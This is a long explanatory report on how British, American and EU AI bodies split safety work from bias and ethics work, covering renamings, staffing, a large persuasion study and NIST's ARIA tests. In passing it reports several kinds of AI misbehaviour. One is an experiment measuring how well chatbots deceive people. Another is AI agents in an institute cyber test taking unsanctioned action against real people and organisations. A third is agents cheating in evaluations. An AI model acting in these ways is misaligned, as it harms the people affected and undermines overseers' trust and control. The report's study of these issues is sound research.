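Most of the institute's teams work on safety or security. The cyber team measures how much AI helps hackers, the alignment team looks for ways to make very capable systems honest, and the control team studies how to contain a model that may not be aligned. The Human Influence team studies how AI changes people's views and behaviour, and the Societal Resilience team studies what happens as businesses and public services adopt AI.

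One experiment in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, served both AI safety and AI ethics researchers. A "detective" chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender, while the player lies or tells the truth as instructed. A chatbot can take either role. The experiment measures how well AI deceives people. The institute calls such deception "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control", since a system trying to escape oversight would probably have to deceive someone.

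### The early work on bias

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave it a remit that ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed societal impacts as one of four areas for testing. These impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation, psychological effects and damage to democracy.

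In February 2024 the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced two new research directors (Hogarth 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). Geoffrey Irving had led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, came to lead the societal-impacts work. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist whom the institute had named a research director in October 2023, stepped back, partly to concentrate on other projects. That left no research director known mainly for work on fairness.

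Hogarth also said the institute's "core KPI", its main measure of progress, was its staff's combined years of experience in frontier AI. This measure would have counted little of the experience of researchers from other fields, such as a sociologist with 20 years of fieldwork.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two bias studies in the same month. In one, researchers repeated an earlier study of stereotypes with newer image models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained. In the other, they invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career. They chose careers because biased advice could affect what a user later earns. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. With less affluent parents, the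 figures were 13 and 74 per cent. These figures are for this one profile only.

The team said it would next focus on psychological effects and how AI affects what people believe. No post listed on the AI Security Institute's *Blog* over the following year is about bias, so the institute had apparently turned away from the subject well before ministers said so.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few months before the US government took "safety" out of the name of its own institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. It also said the institute would get a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office. In the same announcement,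 Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave his reasons for the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over 18 months, and that the name matched what the public expected of such a body. He also said his department would deal with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work to address discrimination. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) added that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

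The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which listed systemic discrimination, or with the career-advice test. The record better supports the weaker claim that bias had never been the institute's main focus and had already faded from its publications.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms such as bias. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

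In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more worried about the security work itself. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks would clear AI models for military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic along with the new name. By contrast, Bhatti complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the institute was still too preoccupied with risk and should have become a centre for putting AI to use.

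Kyle's letter partly answers Birtwistle, because the Fairness Innovation Challenge is a plan of sorts. But the institute can test models before their public release, and a programme that supports outside projects does not by itself provide that access. Bias researchers probably lost access that the department could not easily replace.

The renaming also treated the two communities' concerns unequally. Kyle told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed within the remit, but bias was no longer part of it.

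### Which ethics topics survived

The May 2025 agenda contains no project on bias, discrimination or privacy, though the institute says it cannot publish everything it does. Other topics from 2023 remain, often with more emphasis on security.

| Topic | In the plans of 2023 and early 2024 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | A testing priority, with two published studies | Gone from the agenda |
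| Privacy | A testing priority | Gone from the agenda, but present in grants |
| Manipulation and persuasion | A testing priority | The main subject of the Human Influence team |
| Psychological harm | A testing priority | Emotional dependence on chatbots, effects of AI advice on wellbeing |
| Fraud and other crime | Mainly cybercrime | A criminal misuse team |
| Overreliance, unstable markets, job losses | Not among the testing priorities | Risks for the Societal Resilience team to track |

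The agenda describes the last row, societal resilience, as "a new research activity for 2025", so the institute took on a broad social subject only months after giving up a narrower one. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud, and instability in financial markets. In the agenda, the institute promised to use statistics along with interviews and field observation, which ethics researchers have long used.

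Describing a topic as a security issue changes the question that researchers ask about it. An ethics researcher might ask whether a bank's fraud detector wrongly freezes migrants' accounts more often than other people's. The institute's criminal misuse team asks how much a chatbot would help a fraudster. Both questions concern fraud and harm to the public, but only the first is about how an institution treats the people its decisions affect.

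Social research also makes up a small part of what the institute publishes. Of the 41 blog posts listed for 2026 up to late October, five were mainly about how people use AI, including for fraud, or how it affects them. They covered chatbots that flatter their users, chatbots that hide being AI, the jobs people give to AI agents, AI help with fraud, and productivity at work. None of the 18 posts after 8 June was on such a subject. During those months, the institute was dealing with an urgent incident in which AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The number of posts is only a rough guide to effort, though, since a study with thousands of participants may take a year and produce one post.

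### The persuasion experiment

The institute's best-known social study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The institute changed its name partway through, which evidently did not stop the work. Five of the ten authors, including Summerfield, worked at the institute, some while also holding university posts. The others came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT.

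Hackenburg and colleagues counted 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK whom they recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The procedure was much the same each time:

1. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view.
2. Chance decided whether they talked to an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and which model and strategy they got. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and some people read a written message instead.
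3. The conversation lasted between two and ten turns. The average was seven turns and nine minutes.
4. Participants rated the same statements again.

The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. The effect of a conversation, measured as the difference in final ratings between the people who had it and the control group, averaged 9.4 points. If both groups began at 45 and the control group stayed there, the other group would finish at about 54.

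Talking to GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained.

The researchers then compared the things that might make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Reward model added to open-source Llama models | 2.32 |
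| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model added to companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Training Llama models to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, one that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the effect of a much larger commercial model. Controls on the biggest AI companies would therefore not be enough to keep persuasive AI away from people who would misuse it.

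Personal information made less difference to persuasion than many people had feared, as did several techniques from human campaigning. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Making many factual claims worked, with each claim associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers used AI to extract and check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81 per cent as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more convincing. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing so many claims may run out of good ones.

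The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings had an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims made with these settings were inaccurate.

These results come from paid participants, and few voters may choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The studies also measured ratings on a scale rather than votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) partly addresses this by testing whether models could get people to sign real UK petitions. Ordinary use of chatbots looks less worrying than use designed to persuade. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 13 per cent of eligible UK voters asked chatbots for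 information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In trials with 2,858 people, talking to AI improved political knowledge as much as searching the web did.

### What each discipline contributed

Most of the persuasion study's design came from social science: random assignment, a control group, the same attitude questions before and after, and a second survey a month later. The researchers also took the strategies from social science studies of human persuasion. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and a research board at the institute approved the work.

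Other parts of the study came from AI testing. The researchers plotted persuasiveness against the computing power used to train each model, as engineers do for skill at mathematics or coding. They also used AI to count and grade more claims than people could have checked by hand. On 198 messages, its accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The search for the most persuasive combination also follows the logic of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Researchers who test a model's cyberattack skills try to find the most it can do, because a less thorough test might miss a danger. A political scientist studying ordinary chatbot use would have had less reason to train a model specifically to persuade.

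The experiment belongs to the human-interaction layer that Weidinger and colleagues had found neglected in 2023. It is good evidence that a workplace with both kinds of expertise can do such work on a large scale, but weaker evidence that the work needed such a workplace, since half the authors had no post at the institute. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has since reused the experiment's facts-and-evidence instruction to test newer models from four companies.

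### Grants for outside researchers

Some of the ethics topics missing from the institute's own agenda reappeared in its grants. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, published in April 2025, the institute announced 20 projects, each receiving up to £200,000 for research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice.

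Two projects dealt with privacy, one on AI that works out a photograph's location and the other on AI in wearable devices. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London received a grant to study how workplaces can counter AI risks, and a team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin University worked on "ethically informed" safety for AI in the public sector. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both at Oxford, worked on how AI should handle hard choices, a question close to value alignment. None of the 20 titles mentions bias, fairness or discrimination.

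Applications opened in October 2024, before the renaming, so the mix of subjects partly reflects the earlier remit. The programme was small. Twenty grants of £200,000 come to at most £4 million, whereas the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the institute runs with outside partners, had reached £27 million by February 2026. The grants broadened the research the institute paid for, but they did little to bring ethics researchers into daily contact with its safety staff, because the recipients stayed at their own universities and companies.

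### Recruitment and pay in 2026

By June 2026 the institute was recruiting for a team called Societal Impacts, which was also the name of the institute's original programme. The *Research Engineer* advertisement listed the team's subjects as crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving away secrets or access). In 2025 these subjects had been spread over several teams. Societal Impacts may be an umbrella for those teams, since the institute was still publishing under the Human Influence label in June 2026.

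Applicants had to be able to write Python code and follow recent machine learning papers. The institute also welcomed a specialism in social or political science, economics, cognitive science, criminology, security studies or AI safety. The list did not include ethics, law or philosophy, although it allowed for "another relevant field". A fairness researcher who programs could have applied, but not one who works mainly through interviews or legal analysis. The post was for an engineer, so the advertisement is limited evidence about the rest of the team.

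Most offers would fall between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on level. Each salary combines civil service base pay with a "technical allowance". At the lowest level, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the salary.

Technical safety posts may well use the same pay scale. The advertisement justifies the pay by the need for expertise in "frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures". That is an odd description of research on fraud and wellbeing, and it reads like standard wording for all the institute's technical jobs. An advertisement for an alignment or control post with the same figures would confirm this. Staff in other roles could still be paid less than engineers. If the institute hired an interviewer at the lowest level without the allowance, that person would earn at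 least £25,150 less than the engineer.

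## Bias researchers and catastrophic-risk evaluators at the US standards institute NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It already employed AI bias researchers when it published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. That November, the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and five months later a leading alignment researcher joined the new institute's management. This brought people from the safety community into the same agency as the bias researchers, making NIST an unusually direct case of a shared workplace.

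### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The new arrival, Paul Christiano, had led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and started the testing project that became METR. In March 2024, before the Commerce Department announced his appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether those sources worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to resign or what those people studied.

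Some of the objections were to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. Staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the safety institute's objectivity. Critics of effective altruism call its concern with existential risk a distraction.

Other objections were to the hiring process. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through it without telling anyone, reportedly on direct orders from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. A scientist could object to that without opposing AI safety research. In December 2023, members of Congress from both parties had already complained that NIST had announced no competition for the safety institute's research grants. They were worried about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with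 its own links to effective altruism, so complaints about process were hard to separate from complaints about beliefs.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists answered both complaints. He said that President Biden's executive order on AI had asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified", and that the order's tight deadlines required fast hiring. The deadlines are a fair answer to the complaint about speed, but not to the one about secrecy. Christiano's qualifications are a weaker answer to the complaint about beliefs, because a well-qualified person can still have a one-sided view of which risks deserve attention.

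Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists. He said NIST had always done "highly grounded" measurement research and that testing for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory". A measurement scientist might be uneasy about such testing without caring much about fairness, so the dispute may have been partly between measurement scientists and safety researchers.

Christiano got the job in April 2024. Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff who might be planning to leave and found none, but the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so some may have left quietly. There is reasonable evidence that some people at NIST were angry, but none of a walkout. Their anger was about a colleague who had not yet arrived, so it is not evidence for or against contact theory, the claim that contact between groups reduces prejudice.

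### How ARIA tests AI with real users

In May 2024 NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a research programme on what happens when people use AI in controlled but realistic conditions. Its first leader, Reva Schwartz, was also NIST's principal investigator on AI bias. The other leaders' fields included psychology, human-computer interaction and social science, according to NIST's slide presentation *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

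ARIA tests each application at three levels:

1. In model testing, evaluators send a fixed list of prompts to see what the application can do.
2. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules.
3. In field testing, people use it for an everyday task and then fill in a questionnaire.

These levels cover the first two layers of the DeepMind framework but not the third, effects on society as a whole.

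*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. A TV guide had to avoid revealing plots, which stood in for protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, which stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid inventing places and routes, which stood in for stating falsehoods with confidence.

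The two communities' interests are closest in the TV task, because privacy researchers and weapons evaluators both want to know whether a system will withhold the information it should. NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so a system could not pass by refusing every request.

It is less clear whether the stand-ins predict the real risks. A tester planning a single dinner could notice that a meal planner missed a nut allergy, but would not see discrimination, which is a pattern across groups of people. Someone who wants a weapon will also try harder than someone who wants to know how a TV show ends. To check, evaluators would have to test the same applications for both a stand-in and the real risk, and see whether the results agree.

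### What the pilot found

ARIA scores applications from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. In the full pilot report, NIST (2025) gave three examples, each for a different application.

| Level of testing | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

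The field-testing and red-teaming scores each match the average of two ratings, one from trained annotators who read the conversations and one from the testers. For the TV guide in field testing, annotators gave 3.58 and testers gave 5.00, for an average of 4.29. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level does not offset a bad one at another.

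A developer who had run only the fixed prompts on the TV guide would have seen a score of 2.29 and missed the higher score from ordinary users. The meal planner, by contrast, did by far its worst on the fixed prompts. Those prompts were demanding, with requests for Fourth of July hamburgers for a coeliac patient and for meat "the more raw, the better". The levels also used different sets of questions, which may account for part of the gaps. NIST warns against comparing one application with another.

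Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations. In 111 of 741 judgements, or 15 per cent, they could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. They were often unsure even though the conversations were about recipes, routes and television plots, and it is harder to judge whether an answer is discriminatory or would help someone make a weapon.

The example scores measure validity, which here means how well the output met the task's requirements. The pilot produced no score for bias, although the programme's first leader was a bias specialist.

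### Whether the two groups shared staff or methods

There is no sign that ARIA and the safety institute shared staff. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) lists each author as affiliated with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory or as an outside associate. One associate was Rumman Chowdhury, who had stepped back from the UK institute a few months earlier. Christiano was not an author. The author list is only moderately good evidence that the staffs were separate, because colleagues can advise on a project without signing the plan.

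NIST did intend to connect the two groups' work. Schwartz told *On Point*, from the defence-technology association AFCEA, that ARIA's results would "inform the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute over time". She added that the institute's consortium of outside organisations might help run ARIA-style tests on a larger scale. But by the time the pilot report came out in November 2025, the safety institute had a new name and a narrower remit.

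The two groups' methods overlap only in part. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the renamed institute, covers automated tests, whereas ARIA depends on human testers. Both groups worry about validity. In a post on measurement science, the renamed institute complained that many evaluators do not say precisely what they measured (NIST). But each group could have picked up that concern from NIST's long tradition of measurement research without talking to the other.

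A better opportunity came late in 2026, when NIST asked for comments on draft guidance about "uplift", which usually means how much better people perform a task with AI's help. Evaluators need human participants to test whether a chatbot helps novices grow a virus, and ARIA's staff know how to run tests with people. If ARIA's staff helped write the guidance, it would be the first clear case of the two groups at NIST sharing a method.

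### Instructions to partners and a new name

In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, Fortune (2025) reported that planned layoffs might end the safety institute because most of its staff were still on probation. The institute continued, but its instructions changed.

In March 2025 NIST issued a new agreement for scientists who worked with the safety institute. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes the changes, relying on a report in *Wired*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and told them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged partners to look for discrimination in models' output. Smith, who runs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, was arguing against the change. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities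 highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

"Ideological bias" differs from the bias that ethics researchers study. Smith and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English and found that its replies to varieties other than standard American or British were 25 per cent worse for demeaning content and 15 per cent worse for condescension. A chatbot could be politically neutral and still treat those users badly. A partner who followed the new wording literally might test for political bias without testing how the chatbot responds to different dialects.

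In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group, MacKenzie called this "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is right about tests for severe misuse, which stayed in the remit. But the department also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments, which is an odd task for a body that tests the same technology.

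The administration went further in July, when Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with what he called "ideological agendas" and the White House planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal AI guidelines (Michigan Public, 2025). Trump said the government would buy only AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", which brought back the word "fairness" within months but with a different meaning.

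ARIA continued after these changes. Schwartz had planned to add more risks from spring 2025, but the next publications were the report on the pilot and, in September 2026, a manual for planning ARIA-style tests (NIST). Schwartz is not credited on either. In August 2026 NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a broader method for measuring the effects of AI systems in real use. The research on human users therefore continued, with more emphasis on helping organisations adopt AI.

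Bias also remained a small part of the work. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups. FedScoop lists one on the bias and limitations of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security. The consortium is the closest thing NIST has to a shared venue for the two communities, though its members come from outside organisations and the two subjects are in separate groups.

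### The centre in late 2026

By October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump wants Americans to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide grounding of flights.

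NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a remit that covers "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", along with the abilities and hidden flaws of foreign systems. It doesn't mention discrimination or loss of control, so the formal remit now covers less of alignment researchers' work too. In practice the centre still studies some of their questions. It has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem closely related to reward hacking.

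The centre is small and has had trouble keeping a director. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

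In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST lists later publications from the centre, including one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that month, and guidance on handling incidents during training. The missing reports may therefore be mainly on American models, which would matter more to anyone who wants an independent check on American companies.

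The White House has also taken more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

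### Separating the shared agency from the change of government

Trump was inaugurated only nine months after Christiano's appointment, and his administration then changed the instructions for both safety and fairness research at the same time. If the two groups at NIST wrote little together in 2025, the threat of layoffs or an order to stop using each other's vocabulary could explain it as easily as mutual dislike.

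Signs of agreement are also hard to interpret. Both groups now describe their work as measurement science that helps people adopt AI. This shared language is weak evidence that they learned from each other, because both had reason to use the terms their political superiors preferred and could have done so without meeting.

The most useful evidence would come from those nine months in 2024. Internal records could show whether ARIA's staff reviewed the safety institute's tests, whether anyone moved between the two groups, and whether the people who reportedly threatened to resign went on to work with Christiano. Interviews would also help, although the following two years may have led people to remember their old disagreements as smaller than they were.

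## The EU AI Office and its double task of systemic risk and fundamental rights

The EU AI Office's legal task covers the concerns of both communities. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act's definition of these models' "systemic risks" includes harm to the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Because the Office's remit is set in law, it is harder to change than the remits of the British and American institutes, which ministers and presidents have narrowed without passing a law. Even so, the Office and the outside experts who advised it have mostly treated the two subjects separately.

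### How one office came to hold both tasks

The European Commission (2024) set up the Office in January 2024, several months before the AI Act came into force. The Act aims to address "risks to health, safety and fundamental rights", according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems, meaning finished products for particular uses, such as sorting job applications. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act therefore protects people's rights through its rules for both "high-risk" systems and models.

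Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. A risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
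3. It can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

The Act's recitals, or explanatory notes, point towards a broad reading. *Recital 110*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the possible effects and states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

The duties that follow from the Act fall to different enforcers.

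| Article | Duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 51–52 | Providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | AI Office |
| 53–54 | Providers document their models and respect copyright; those outside the EU appoint a representative | AI Office |
| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | AI Office |
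| 27 | Public bodies and some private ones assess the effect on rights before using certain high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| 77 | Equality bodies and other rights authorities can obtain documents about high-risk systems | National authorities |

A model counts as having systemic risk if it is among the most capable. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

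The division between the Office and national authorities is only partial. If one company provides both a model and a system built on it, Article 75 gives the Office powers over the system too. Serious incidents under Article 55 also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so providers may have to report discrimination to the Office, as they do dangerous cyberattacks.

### Units, staff and outside experts

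The Office has a unit called AI Safety and another called Regulation and Compliance. When the Commission announced this structure in May 2024, it assigned the safety unit to identify systemic risks and ways to reduce them, while the compliance unit would contribute to investigations and impose sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four other units, which deal with robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for "societal good", and none of the six has fundamental rights in its name.

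Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 were in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission says the Office also employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists, but its list of professions does not show how many of the lawyers work on equality or privacy.

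Judging by the units' names and tasks, safety and rights specialists probably sit in different units, with most of the rights expertise among the compliance lawyers. A lawyer in one unit may still advise an engineer in the other every day, which an organisation chart would not show.

Two outside bodies have the same division. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and the alert can trigger an evaluation of the model. A separate forum of companies, universities and civil society mainly gives advice, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat on it. The panel could also send an alert about discrimination, but it would have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, and the meaning of that term was long disputed.

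### How discrimination lost its place in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of Article 55 to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write it, and gave them legal advice. Nine of them worked on the systemic risk chapter. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI, lists among them a co-founder and an early member of the UK institute, researchers on AI governance and model testing, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The speaker describes none of the nine as a specialist in discrimination.

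Discrimination nevertheless began on the main list of systemic risks.

| Draft | Risks on the main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | On the main list |
| Second | 5 | On the main list, except for intentional misuse |
| Third | 4 | On an optional list |
| Final | 4 | Providers must consider it, but assess it fully only if they find that it is systemic |

The first draft listed "large-scale illegal discrimination" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The digital rights group CDT (2024) objected that the words "large-scale" made this category too narrow. It also thought the drafters were giving theoretical catastrophes too much weight compared with bias that researchers had already found, so it asked them to assess the probability and severity of each risk openly.

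The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept discrimination on its main list of risks, giving the example of "widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decision systems". It put privacy, surveillance and sexual images of children or of people who had not consented on a second list, which companies had to consider when looking for further risks.

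The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left companies responsible for "selecting" which risks were significant enough to assess further. Only four were compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025), Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris protested that the draft had moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to the optional list. Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staff member.

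### The drafters' reasons and the objections

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' view that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's rules on data protection, online platforms and dominant technology companies. CDT replied that each leaves gaps. The platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and an AI company may not run such a service. The law on dominant companies does not require them to assess rights. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, and these may not include a bias in someone else's model.

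The drafters also thought that rights risks arise more clearly in finished systems than in models. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter CDT published against the draft, counters that how companies train and adjust a model affects the risk in every product built on it. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every car that contains them. The comparison fits biases that stay the same from product to product better than harms that depend on the use. For example, a model that guesses people's age might be harmless in a photo album but discriminatory in recruitment.

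According to the joint letter, the drafters also wanted to make compliance easier by building on safety frameworks that many companies already had. The signatories objected that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited meaningfully addressed human rights and child abuse material. Companies had written these frameworks for severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and left bias to other teams and policies, as Google did. If the signatories are right, the drafters reproduced this division of labour in the Code.

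The main disagreement was over the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The drafters read them as excluding any risk that does not come from what the most advanced models can do. Their opponents argued that a model's wide use could be enough for a risk to count, and the lead negotiators of the AI Act supported this view in a public letter. The European Commission had given "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk in its FAQ.

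The wording of Article 3(65) supports the drafters' reading, because it treats reach as one way to have a significant impact, not as an alternative to the first condition. But their reading would oddly let a provider set aside harms that come from having many users, even though the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk partly because it has many users. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which was apparently below the computing threshold but could still be designated. Even then, the third draft would not have required DeepSeek to address the model's biases.

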